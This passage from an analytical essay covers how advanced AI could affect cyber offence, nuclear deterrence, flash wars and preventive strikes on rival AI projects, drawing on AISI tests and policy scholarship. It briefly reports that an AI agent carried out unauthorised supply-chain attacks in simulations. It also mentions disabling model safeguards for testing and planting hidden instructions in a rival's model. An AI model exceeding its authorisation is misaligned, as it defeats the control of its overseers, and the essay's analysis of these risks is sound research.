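AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then significantly exceeded even the faster trend. In May AISI couldn't tell whether this was a single jump or the start of a new trend, but the December result makes a single jump less likely.

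A country may not keep a lead in cyber AI for long. AISI found in 2026 that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If that pattern holds, a government with the best cyber AI will be the only one able to attack this way for a short period, and will then have to fear the same attack from others.

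### What the tests leave out

Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security staff or AI system responded to the intrusion. AISI had turned off one important set of Windows protections for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest patches. Help Net Security notes that a misconfigured router also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users.

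Other features of the test may understate what the models can do. AISI called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", and said a bigger budget or a human guide might improve them. Peter Haigh, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. But he cautions in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

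A military first strike would require much more than breaking into an enemy's computers. The models finished the test when they recovered a scrambled form of an administrator's password. Someone who has this scrambled password can take control of the machines, but the test didn't measure how much damage an attacker could then do or how quickly the owner could recover. AISI also disabled the models' safeguards. That difference should matter little in a war, since a government could presumably train or obtain a model without them.

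The attacker would also have to make many systems fail at the same moment. It might get into some within hours and others only after days, and it would have to stay hidden in the first until it had reached the last. Suppose a military can send orders through five separate networks and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of disabling each. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of disabling all five is only 59 per cent. The chance of disabling a civilian company's network is a poor guide to the chance for military systems, some of which have no internet connection and run software that few outsiders have seen.

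### Finding flaws and closing them

An AI system that finds flaws for an attacker can also find them for the owner. Lohn expects AI to discover more flaws and to shorten the time needed to write patches. But installing a patch often takes much longer than writing it, because an update may require a restart or cause an outage. In a study that Axelrod and Iliev cite, about 30 per cent of publicly known flaws were still unpatched after a month. Lohn therefore thinks AI could help more by testing updates than by writing them faster.

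Haigh now wants organisations to deal with flaws within hours. Armed forces may find this especially hard during a crisis, when nobody wants to restart a warning network. An attacker that can turn a newly announced flaw into a working attack overnight would gain the most from any delay.

Whether patching can disarm an attacker depends on how often the two sides find the same flaws. Between 2009 and 2012, researchers found more than 400 serious flaws in the Firefox browser and more than 800 in Chrome. Only about 3 to 5 per cent were rediscovered independently within three years. Such a flaw has a persistence close to 1, so an attacker can hold it with little risk of losing it. These figures come from a time when people did most of the searching. Rivals that search the same software with similar AI systems may find the same flaws much more often, which would help defenders and put attackers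 under more pressure to use a flaw before it is patched. Researchers would learn more about this pressure by measuring how often AI systems rediscover the same flaws than by running another break-in test.

Defenders have some advantages that AI could increase. Lohn notes that they can run large models on their own hardware and give them access to everything on the network. An attacker inside that network must either use only as much computing as will go unnoticed, or send data to its own servers and risk discovery. Defenders can also take a system offline if they can't protect it. But AI will produce more code for them to defend, and AI systems added to a network may be easy to deceive.

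### Could the victim still reply?

Past cyberattacks have done real damage without leaving the victim helpless. Stuxnet disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Iran seems to have repaired the damage within two months, and Axelrod and Iliev estimate that the attack delayed its nuclear programme by about six months. Iran later attacked the oil company Saudi Aramco, reaching 30,000 workstations. The company's most important systems were unharmed because they were on isolated networks. The cleanup took four days.

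Neither victim was trying to launch a military reply within hours. An oil company can survive four days without its office computers, but four days without military communications might decide the opening of a war. How much an outage matters depends on what the attacker can do before it ends. A cyberattack helps disarm the victim if the attacker can seize territory or destroy the victim's forces before communications return. Without a follow-up attack ready, it only angers a rival that still has its weapons.

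The strategist Lawrence Freedman, whom Healey and Jervis cite, objected to the idea of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" by asking how the first blow would lead to a lasting political gain. He expected victims to respond, possibly with ordinary military force, even while they were struggling to restore power.

Offline backups shorten the outage if their owner has tested them and made them before the intruder arrived, since a later copy may contain the intruder's hidden code. Forces that can operate without the network offer better protection. Units with their own radios, fuel and standing orders can fight while headquarters rebuilds its computers. Even a perfect attack on the central network would then barely improve the attacker's chance of winning, so it would not create the kind of first-strike advantage that makes a peaceful settlement unstable in Fearon's theory. Nuclear forces are the hardest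 to make independent of the central network, because leaders want central control over every launch.

The computers that run AI are a new target for cyberattack. Lohn observes that the most capable systems need expensive chips in large data centres. If this remains true, each side's supply of chips could limit how many AI agents it can run and how capable they are. An attacker that disabled its rival's data centres first might stop both its automated attacks and its defence. Reciprocal fear might then lead each side to strike first. An attack meant to delay the training of a more powerful AI would instead be preventive.

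Dispersal helps against this danger, as it does with missiles. If a military runs its AI in three data centres and an attacker has an 80 per cent chance of disabling each, it loses all three about 51 per cent of the time. With ten centres, it loses them all only about 11 per cent of the time. These figures hold only if the attacks succeed or fail independently. If the centres run the same software, a single flaw may expose all of them, and ten are hardly safer than three. Running different software at different sites, and keeping copies of the models on machines with no network connection, would limit the loss.

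A military that lost all its AI computing would still have its ships, missiles and people. It could still retaliate unless they depended on AI to operate. Lohn warns that organisations may remove manual controls as they adopt AI, or let their staff forget how to use them. A country that became dependent on AI could give its rival a reason to strike first that did not come from the rival's own technology.

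### How the stage of a crisis matters

Healey and Jervis argue that cyber operations can calm a mild crisis but inflame a severe one. They call the calming effect a pressure release, because leaders can act without killing anyone. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes that might have killed 150 people and allowed a cyberattack on Iranian computer systems instead. Iran did not respond with violence. As of 2020, Healey and Jervis knew of no state that had answered another state's cyberattack with armed force.

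Healey and Jervis expect the effect to reverse when a major war seems likely, which they call the "escalation inversion". Leaders who think attacking first gives an advantage are then tempted to use cyber weapons they would otherwise have held back. They compare this to the mobilisation timetables of 1914. The temptation is stronger because cyberattacks are seen as less serious than conventional attacks. In surveys by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, Americans were less willing to retaliate with force for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack that did the same damage. Healey and Jervis point out that an enemy who knows this may think it can get away with a large cyberattack.

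The evidence for the calming effect comes from three decades without a severe crisis between great powers, so it can't show what would happen in one. The evidence for the inversion is mostly reasoning and historical comparison. The war game by Schneider and colleagues offers some support, since teams with access were much more willing to attack the enemy's command network when nuclear war seemed close. Whether cyber capabilities are escalatory is still unsettled, and Healey and Singh (2025), in *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation*, call it one of the most debated questions in the field.

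Healey and Jervis agree with Van Evera that believing in a first-strike advantage is dangerous even when the belief is false. A failed cyberattack could provoke much the same response as a successful one. Governments could help correct such a belief by holding military exercises without their networks and letting rivals see that their forces can still operate. They would have to do this before a crisis, because once war seemed close, a rival might mistake an exercise for preparation to attack.

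AI could weaken the pressure release by making small attacks so frequent that one starts a crisis. It could also make cyber forces harder to restrain. During the Cuban missile crisis, American commanders used depth charges against Soviet submarines because standard procedure allowed it, without knowing that the submarines carried nuclear weapons. Healey and Jervis worry that rival cyber teams with similar freedom will be deep in each other's networks when the next such crisis begins. AI agents might be worse than human teams at following orders. AISI found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A government that uses such agents in quiet times needs a reliable way to stop them before a crisis becomes severe.

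## Whether AI could make a disarming military strike possible

A cyberattack that cuts a nuclear country's commanders off from their forces does not destroy the country's missiles. To prevent retaliation permanently, the attacker has to destroy the missiles before the commanders regain contact, or shoot them down after launch. No government could be confident of doing this to a large and well-protected arsenal today, but some analysts think a country with a big enough lead in AI might be.

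### What has to survive

Under Schelling's test in chapter 10 of *The Strategy of Conflict*, a balance is safe when both sides can retaliate no matter who strikes first. Equal arsenals can fail this test. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in known, exposed places, and each missile carries ten warheads. Either country could aim two warheads at each of the other's missiles by firing only 20 of its own, so both have a strong reason to strike first. A country with just 50 missiles in submarines that nobody can find would be harder to disarm than either.

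Schelling argued that a defence that saved much of the bomber force could deter an attack altogether, while a defence of Chicago with an even chance of stopping a large bomb would be little comfort. In his view, a missile gives its owner a reason to fire first if it is accurate enough to destroy other missiles, but not if it can only hit something as large as a city. He thought the US Navy had to look for ways to detect submarines, in case the Soviet Union found one first, but should hope that none existed.

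He also foresaw a problem that AI surveillance could make worse. Once missiles can hit whatever the enemy has located, forces can no longer rely on concrete for protection and have to survive by moving and hiding. Hurricane winds once grounded a very large part of the American B-36 bomber fleet. It mattered a great deal whether the Soviet Union knew only that this could happen, or knew on the day that the bombers couldn't fly.

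### Four hundred launchers

Suppose a country has 400 launchers and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average four survive, and the chance that none survives is about 1.8 per cent (0.99^400). The attacker would need about a 99.97 per cent chance against each launcher, or one failure in roughly 3,800 attempts, to have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all.

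| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | Practically zero |
| 99% | 4 | 1.8% |
| 99.9% | 0.4 | 67% |
| 99.974% | 0.1 | 90% |

Extra warheads can make up for misses, but not for launchers the attacker hasn't found. If one warhead has a 90 per cent chance of destroying a launcher, three independent ones have a 99.9 per cent chance, so an attacker with 1,200 warheads could reach the third row. But if the attacker has a 98 per cent chance of locating each launcher, on average eight of the 400 go undetected and survive, however many warheads the attacker has.

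These figures hold only if the launchers survive or fail independently, and they may not. All 400 may depend on the same command network for the order to fire. In the extreme case, an attack on that network has a 99 per cent chance of preventing every launcher from firing until missiles destroy them all, and a 1 per cent chance of stopping none. The average number that can still fire is four, as before, but the chance that none can fire rises from 1.8 to 99 per cent. An attacker who cannot destroy every launcher separately therefore has good reason to look for something they all depend on.

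A weakness shared across the attacker's systems can also ruin an attack. If the same software identifies every target, a type of decoy that works at one site may work at all of them.

### Finding submarines and missile trucks

In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed three routes to a disarming strike. The attacker could find and destroy all the victim's weapons, disable its command network, or intercept the missiles it fires back. They think deterrence will probably survive all three.

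Silos don't move, so an attacker would mainly need to find submarines and the trucks that carry some Russian and Chinese missiles. AI could help find submarines by combining weak evidence from sonar recordings, the slight disturbance a steel hull makes in the local magnetic field, and satellite radar images of faint wakes on the surface. Underwater drones could then follow any submarines it found.

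A disarming strike would require finding the enemy's submarines, which is very hard. Water blocks radar and nearly all other electromagnetic signals. Low-frequency sound travels a long way, but the ocean distorts it, and submarines are getting quieter while shipping makes the ocean noisier. Nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they have sometimes collided underwater. Better software can pick out a faint signal only if the signal reaches a sensor. Covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, most of which can't operate for long, and an enemy could sabotage sensors near its own coast.

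In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) is more confident that satellites could help find submarines. In some conditions, satellite radar can detect the wake of a moving submarine. In clear weather, satellites that emit laser pulses might detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface. Pimpale accepts that both methods would reveal a submarine only temporarily, so the attacker would still need underwater drones to track it. He expects AI to make the drones more independent and the satellites much cheaper.

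Missile trucks are an easier problem for AI. The United States probably already collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and photographs of the launchers are public because China parades them through Beijing. Winter-Levy says AI would help most by shrinking the area to attack. In a hypothetical example, if a truck can drive at 60 kilometres an hour and the attacking missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the truck may be anywhere within 30 kilometres of where a satellite last saw it. If each warhead destroys trucks within 3 kilometres, the attacker needs at least 100 warheads to cover that circle. If the missile takes only ten minutes, the minimum falls to about 11.

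The defender can make its missile trucks harder to find. Doubling a truck's speed quadruples the area an attacker must search after losing sight of it. Tunnels, dummy trucks and netting over roads are also cheap, and none of them requires advanced AI. In a crisis, a country could shoot down surveillance satellites and move its trucks while the enemy couldn't see them, though that would look like preparation for war.

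Fearon makes the fullest case for countermeasures in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He argues that a defender can use decoys to make the attacker's task as hard as it likes. He also argues that if submarines in the oceans became easy to detect, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no enemy submarine could follow.

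Defenders have not always reacted in time. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was sometimes good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Winter-Levy thinks this tracking never came close to making a disarming strike possible, but it shows that one side's submarines can remain exposed for years.

A surprise attack in peacetime would be easier than one in a crisis. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* points out that Russia and China normally keep their missile trucks in garrisons, and that most countries keep only some of their missile submarines at sea. The attacker would then have to find a handful of submarines and hit everything else quickly. An attack after weeks of tension, the case that matters most for mutual fear, would face forces that had already dispersed.

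### Silencing the command network

AI could help an attacker follow mobile command posts or aim at the satellites that detect launches, but Winter-Levy thinks its most plausible contribution is to cyberattacks on warning systems and launch orders.

The American network has more than 150 separate systems. Some countries have command bunkers 700 metres underground that could probably survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon, so locating them wouldn't help an attacker much. An attacker would also have trouble knowing whether its software worked. Testing it on the real network would look like the start of a war, and a simulation would be only as accurate as the attacker's intelligence about that secret network.

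Fearon adds that this route can only gain time, and he expects countries to respond by disconnecting more of their systems from outside networks and using paper codes that only the sender and receiver hold. Pimpale agrees that an attacker is unlikely to hack a warning system outright, but thinks AI might find enough flaws to delay the victim or make it doubt what it sees. A delay of a few minutes could matter. He estimates that a submarine close to the coast could hit targets 2,000 kilometres away in about ten minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess a warning and order a reply.

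Some countries have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British missile submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if an attack had killed its leaders. In the example with 400 launchers, such arrangements remove much of the benefit of attacking the network, because a launcher that needs no new order can still fire.

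### Shooting down the survivors

With missile defence, the attacker would not have to destroy every launcher. Suppose the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of the 400 launchers, each launcher has one warhead, and the defence stops 90 per cent of the warheads that survive. The defence then raises the chance that no warhead gets through from 1.8 to 67 per cent. However, if one submarine carrying 100 warheads escapes, about ten of them get through.

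According to Pimpale, the United States currently has 44 interceptors to defend the country, each with a 55 per cent chance of a hit. It would need to fire three at each warhead to have a 90 per cent chance of stopping it, so the system could deal with about 14 warheads. In January 2025 President Trump announced a much larger system, the Golden Dome. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) lists it among the signs that nuclear powers are investing in deterrence instead of cooperation.

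An interceptor has to distinguish a warhead from the decoys around it, then hit it while it travels at about 20 times the speed of sound, all within half an hour of launch. AI could better distinguish the two and predict flight paths faster. But its developers would need data on enemy decoys, and the enemy can hide its decoys or stage misleading missile tests. Winter-Levy cites a possible cost of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a defence that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's.

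Pimpale's argument depends on AI lowering that cost. If a new missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the side building missiles wins the competition. He expects AI to do most of the design, testing paperwork and management that make military hardware expensive, and to cut costs by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. If interceptors cost $100,000 each, defence would become cheaper than attack. In the longer essay, he imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. So many are needed partly because satellites circle the Earth, which leaves only a small share of them near any one launch site at any moment.

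His figures don't quite support this. Going from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold saving. A tenfold saving would make an interceptor cost as much as the missile, and decoys would still be cheaper than both. Even a tenfold saving looks hard to reach. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and administration make up between half and just over two-thirds of spending. Even if AI did all of that work for free, the companies would have to cut their other spending, which includes assembly, launches and materials, by at least two-thirds. Pimpale replies that components are expensive for the same reasons as rockets. Some satellite instruments sell for over $100,000 and contain parts worth a few thousand. That may be right, but no one could confirm it until the factories were built.

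Even a perfect missile shield would not stop bombs delivered by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean. Fearon suggests that a frightened country might smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory in advance, and asks why this would be harder than smuggling drugs. Ukraine has already smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. Hidden bombs would restore deterrence but would be very dangerous, since thieves might find them and an accidental discovery could start a war.

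### Would a lead in AI last long enough?

Although their conclusions differ, Pimpale, Fearon, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani all regard a disarming strike as extremely difficult now and think a defender has ways to prevent one. Pimpale even says that the ability to retaliate tends to be much easier to maintain than a defence. But he thinks a country with better AI could answer each countermeasure faster than its rival could produce the next. Winter-Levy accepts that a dangerous gap could open if AI advances faster than the threatened country can adapt, either because progress is very sudden or because the country's bureaucracy is slow.

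Pimpale estimates that the leader would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead before it could strike. He puts the current American lead over China at about seven months, but expects such gaps to widen as secrecy increases and AI speeds up its own development. Unless they do, the follower will have similar AI long before the leader can strike. The follower would also see much of the buildup, because a government can't easily hide a new fleet of satellites and interceptors. Pimpale suggests, however, that it might disguise orbital weapons as data centres in space.

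Better analysis of intelligence that a country already collects would be much harder for a rival to notice. Winter-Levy considers this a likelier source of sudden danger, since the rival wouldn't know it had to adapt. But better analysis would help only with finding targets, and the attacker would still need enough fast and accurate weapons to hit them.

No state can rehearse a disarming strike, however much computing power it has. The strike would have to work the first time, against a thinking opponent, through thousands of steps. Fearon accepts that AI might produce better simulations, but doubts that anyone could tell whether they were better or badly misleading. Suppose a simulation gives a 99 per cent chance of success, but there is a one in ten chance that it has missed something that would make the strike fail. The real chance of success is then about 89 per cent. Lalwani asks whether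 a president told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon would believe it, and whether he would believe it enough to act.

How certain a leader must be before striking depends on what counts as success. Many academics hold that if even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons got through, destroying the rest would have made no difference to the United States. American policy has long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and that the ability to limit damage is therefore worth having. Pimpale adds that very accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths in the attacked country from millions to tens of thousands. That would weaken one of the moral barriers to an attack, but it would not protect the attacker's own cities.

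Fearon considers a premeditated strike unlikely even if AI improves its chances of success. He is more worried about reciprocal fear in a severe crisis. To illustrate with invented values, suppose peace is worth 0, a successful disarming strike 1, a failed one −100 and suffering the first blow −150. A strike with a 60 per cent chance of success is then worth about −39, which is worse than peace. In a crisis, however, waiting is worth −150 times the chance that the rival attacks, so striking is better than waiting once that chance passes 26 per cent. If AI raises the strike's chance of success to 90 per cent, striking is still worse than peace, but the threshold falls to about 6 per cent. AI could therefore make war more likely even if a disarming strike remained worse than peace.

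### What a frightened country may do

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite Fearon's case for countermeasures but warn, much as Van Evera does, that even unjustified fears of a first strike might make states quick to fire in a crisis. Such fears would be hard to calm because, although a country can count its rival's silos from space, it can't see how well the rival's software reads satellite images, and the rival has no safe way to prove what its software can't find.

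The safest remedies, such as building more launchers, quieter submarines and separate communication lines, take years. A country that thinks it has less time may turn to launch on warning, which means firing when its sensors detect an attack, before any warhead has landed. This saves missiles that would otherwise be destroyed in their silos, but a false alarm can then start a nuclear war.

If warheads might arrive in 10 minutes and leaders need 15 to decide, launch on warning is too slow as well. A country may then let lower-ranking officers or a machine order the launch. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, expect some governments to consider both options if they come to fear domination by a rival's AI. They expect this even though they suspect that nuclear arsenals may resist AI rather well, since the weapons are simple and nobody can reach them through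 a network. One system they describe would fire automatically unless somebody sent it a coded message at regular intervals. Suppose a message is due every day and each one has a one in a million chance of failing. Over ten years, the chance of an accidental launch is about 0.4 per cent for one country and 1.8 per cent if five countries have such systems.

In Schelling's model, these steps raise P, the chance that a country attacks after choosing peace, which gives its rival a reason to take them too. Even the safer precautions carry some of this risk. Winter-Levy notes that missile trucks have more accidents when they drive faster, and that a country that reduces its radio traffic to avoid detection has less control over its forces.

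Raising the alert also creates a problem that Schelling called fatigue. A country that expects an attack can keep its bombers in the air and its crews on duty around the clock, but only for a limited time. The enemy may wait for the aircraft to land. As that moment approaches, the country may feel it has to attack while it is still ready. Dispersing missile trucks could create a similar deadline if the crews can't stay hidden and supplied for long.

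Pimpale expects countries to enlarge their arsenals and rely more on launch on warning as soon as they believe that AI may threaten their forces, even if no one has built a system that works. Experts on AI and nuclear security at workshops held by RAND (2018) had already raised the possibility that AI would spur arms races or make states more likely to use nuclear weapons in a crisis. There is now less to restrain such a race, because New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The following month, President Macron announced that France would enlarge its nuclear arsenal.

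### Flash war and the promise of human control

If both sides automate their responses, they may fight what Scharre has called a "flash war". In the Perry World House volume, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage describes this as a war in which automated systems react to each other and do great harm before people can understand what is happening and step in. The name comes from the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped send American share prices down and most of the way back up within an hour.

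Fighting could begin with the precautions described above. South moves its missile trucks out of their garrisons because it fears they will be attacked. North's software detects the movement and sends drones to follow the trucks. South's software classifies the drones as the start of a disarming strike and jams North's satellites, which North's warning system registers as an attack. The software on each side follows its instructions, and the whole sequence could take less time than a telephone call between the two governments. After 2010, stock exchanges added rules that halt trading in a share when its price moves too fast. No authority can halt fighting between two countries, so the countries would have to build similar pauses into their own systems and trust each other to keep them.

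A country can safely make such pauses only if its forces would survive an attack made in the meantime, so protecting those forces also reduces the risk of a flash war.

In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was a statement of principle, with no inspections or penalties, and Biden left office two months later. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that in September 2026, American and Chinese experts were urging their governments to build on the agreement. None of their proposals had official endorsement, and Washington was wary of limits that might slow its technology. Lora Saalman, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, called the 2024 principle an important point of agreement but saw signs that both countries were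 bringing AI further into their nuclear systems.

The principle covers only the final decision, so a country could still use AI to judge whether an attack is under way, or let an AI agent attack the other country's command network. Melanie Sisson, of the Brookings Institution, proposes that only humans should be able to start such a cyberattack. Tianjiao Jiang, of Fudan University, wants the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they can't use the same words for very different amounts of automation. A president with four minutes to approve a launch that software recommends could claim to be in control without having time to check the warning.

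Two countries can't set a limit on automation for all nine nuclear powers. Several others have also given assurances, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a limit. They point to the Soviet Dead Hand system and expect automation to appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground.

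## Attacks meant to stop a rival's AI project

A country that fears a rival's future AI can make its own nuclear forces harder to destroy or try to stop the rival from building the AI. The best-known argument about stopping a rival is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They expect rivals to sabotage any one state's attempt to dominate AI, using anything from secret cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this balance "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe it already exists.

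Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) differs from mutual assured destruction, in which a country threatens to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a country threatens to attack a project that hasn't yet harmed anyone, so carrying out the threat could start a war.

### Preventive attacks under another name

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accurately call the sabotage "preventive". Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis of their argument about artificial superintelligence (ASI), is among the works that wrongly call this kind of attack "pre-emptive". It uses the word for attacks that China might make on American AI projects to avoid being dominated later. An attack on an AI project would be preemptive if the rival already had a working system and seemed about to use it against the attacker, but most of the proposals concern unfinished systems.

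In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published a report by Jacob Stokes that brought attacks on rival AI projects into the news. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) describes Stokes as calling for the United States to prepare for strikes on Chinese data centres. *Military strikes on China's data centers*, an editorial in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, accuses the report of floating a "preemptive strike" and compares the idea to terrorism.

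CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) makes a milder recommendation, that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Another of its nine recommendations is to open diplomatic channels with China on AI. Stokes assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already exists, and makes no forecast. Wilkins and TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* both wrongly report that he treats AGI as inevitable.

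In passages that TechRadar quotes, Stokes writes that a state that had fallen behind could sabotage the leader's systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Missiles and bombs would be the "final option" and the most dangerous one. All of these attacks would be preventive unless China had already built AGI and seemed about to attack with it.

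Data centres have already been military targets. Iran hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf with missiles during its 2026 war with the United States. But the two countries were already fighting, and Iran wasn't trying to stop anyone from developing superintelligence.

### How the threat is supposed to keep the peace

The argument for deterrence has five steps. Suppose A leads in AI and B is its rival.

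1. B expects that if A alone builds superintelligence, A will be able to impose its will on B.
2. B can see A's project advancing while there is still time to act.
3. B can damage the project badly enough to delay it for a long time.
4. B would rather risk A's retaliation than wait for the project to succeed.
5. A knows all this and would rather slow down than have B attack.

If every step holds, A doesn't race and B doesn't attack. A could still race safely if B didn't understand what was at stake, couldn't see the race or thought its own chances of winning were good.

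Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and estimates the probability of each. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States builds superintelligence alone. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it will attack and delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three claims are true.

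Delaney's figures also imply a 42 per cent chance that China attacks successfully, and a 17 per cent chance that it does so and the United States refuses to back down. The 25 per cent is therefore mainly the chance that an attack forces the United States to retreat. It is little guide to whether a threat alone would be enough, though he notes that an American government expecting this outcome might decide not to race, at least openly. The numbers are his personal judgements. He treats the three claims as largely independent, but also says China is less likely to attack if it expects a strong American response.

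Delaney lists possible attacks from mildest to most extreme, and considers each kind much less likely than the milder ones before it. The mildest are cyberattacks and unattributed sabotage, such as paying criminals to cut a data centre's cables. He then lists the assassination of leading researchers, conventional missile strikes and nuclear strikes on AI facilities. The most extreme is a nuclear explosion high above the United States, which would destroy electronics across much of the country.

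### Seeing the project, reaching it and risking a reply

AI development has no event as clear as a missile launch. The most commonly suggested red line is the point at which AI systems start to speed up their own development, but this may happen gradually. Delaney points out that the United States could enlarge its data centres and training runs a little at a time, so that China never had an obvious moment to act. Defenders of MAIM can answer that vague threats also deter. Russia doesn't know exactly which flights into NATO airspace would get its aircraft shot down, but it probably makes fewer of them than it would if NATO never fired. China could also start with small acts of sabotage, which would show the United States what China wouldn't tolerate before either side used missiles.

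A vague limit is more dangerous if either side misjudges how far the project has got. Rendall and colleagues observe that nobody can count AI capability like planes or missiles, and that existing measurements are imprecise and often wrong. Satellites can show the size of a data centre, but not which algorithms it runs. A sudden improvement in algorithms could let A finish before B noticed, and a false report of such an improvement could lead B to attack a project that was still years from success.

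Analysts also disagree about whether B could do enough damage. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that states can sabotage AI development now, because security at most AI companies is lax and the data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily. A developer could respond by dividing a training run among many sites or by building protected ones. Delaney, defending MAIM, replies that this would take time and money, which might let the rival catch up. He adds that China could plant hidden instructions in an American model, or merely claim to have done so, which might make the United States afraid to use the model for military work. A false claim would take little effort, but American engineers might soon discover the bluff.

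The strongest objection to missile strikes is that the target has nuclear weapons. Nuclear powers have so far avoided major direct wars with each other. An attack on AI facilities might also do more harm than intended, because the same facilities support the economy and the armed forces. A state's own nuclear weapons also reduce its motive to attack. If they can survive anything its rival's AI could do to them, the rival's lead is much less threatening.

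Theft may also be a safer choice for B than sabotage. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argues that China could probably steal an advanced American model and so stay competitive even if its own industry fell behind. An intruder who can reach a model to damage it can often copy it too. Delaney replies that a copied model might not be enough, because China has fewer of the computers needed to run it.

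### When arming is a choice

In Powell's model of preventive war, one state becomes stronger, and only war can stop this. But governments usually choose whether to build a new weapon. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro accounted for this choice. They found that peace holds if a rival can see the decision to arm, because the threat of preventive war deters any buildup large enough to justify an attack. If a state might arm in secret, its rival may attack on suspicion.

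Suppose A and B divide something worth 1. A's share is 0.4 now and would rise to 0.7 if A spent 0.03 to complete an AI project. B can stop the project by going to war, in which each side would lose 0.1.

| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A has no project | A 0.40, B 0.60 | A 0.30, B 0.50 |
| A has a project | A 0.67, B 0.30 | A 0.27, B 0.50 |

If B can see the project, it will attack, since it gets 0.5 by attacking and 0.3 otherwise. A knows this and doesn't start the project, because it would end up with 0.27 instead of 0.4.

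Now suppose B can't see whether A has a project. B should attack if it thinks the chance of one is above a third. If A never started a project, B would have no reason to attack, and A could then safely start one. In the only equilibrium, A starts the project a third of the time and B attacks nine times out of ten, so two-thirds of B's attacks would hit a country with no project.

Debs and Monteiro also found that the more effective preventive war is, the more often it will hit states that aren't arming. In the example, if B lost only 0.03 by attacking, it would need just a 10 per cent suspicion to attack, and nine attacks out of ten would be mistakes. Cyberattacks that do the attacker little harm could likewise lead to more mistaken attacks on AI projects. Their main historical case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which was meant to stop weapons programmes that Iraq no longer had.

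Imperfect intelligence can be enough to keep the peace. If B had a 70 per cent chance of detecting the project and attacked only when it did, A would expect 0.39 from starting it, slightly less than the 0.4 it already has. A would then hold back, and B would have no reason to attack on suspicion. Any chance of detection above 67.5 per cent would deter A in this way. Inspections that raised B's chance from 60 to 70 per cent could therefore prevent a war, even though B would still miss three projects in ten.

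AI development fits this model only in part. A government that ordered a crash programme to build superintelligence would be making the kind of choice Debs and Monteiro describe, and rivals might be able to see the construction. In the United States, however, private companies make many of the important decisions, and they build AI to earn money. A foreign threat would work only if the American government was willing and able to restrain those companies. Some of the shift in power might also come from ordinary economic growth, as in Powell's model, and no government is likely to give up growth because of a rival's threat.

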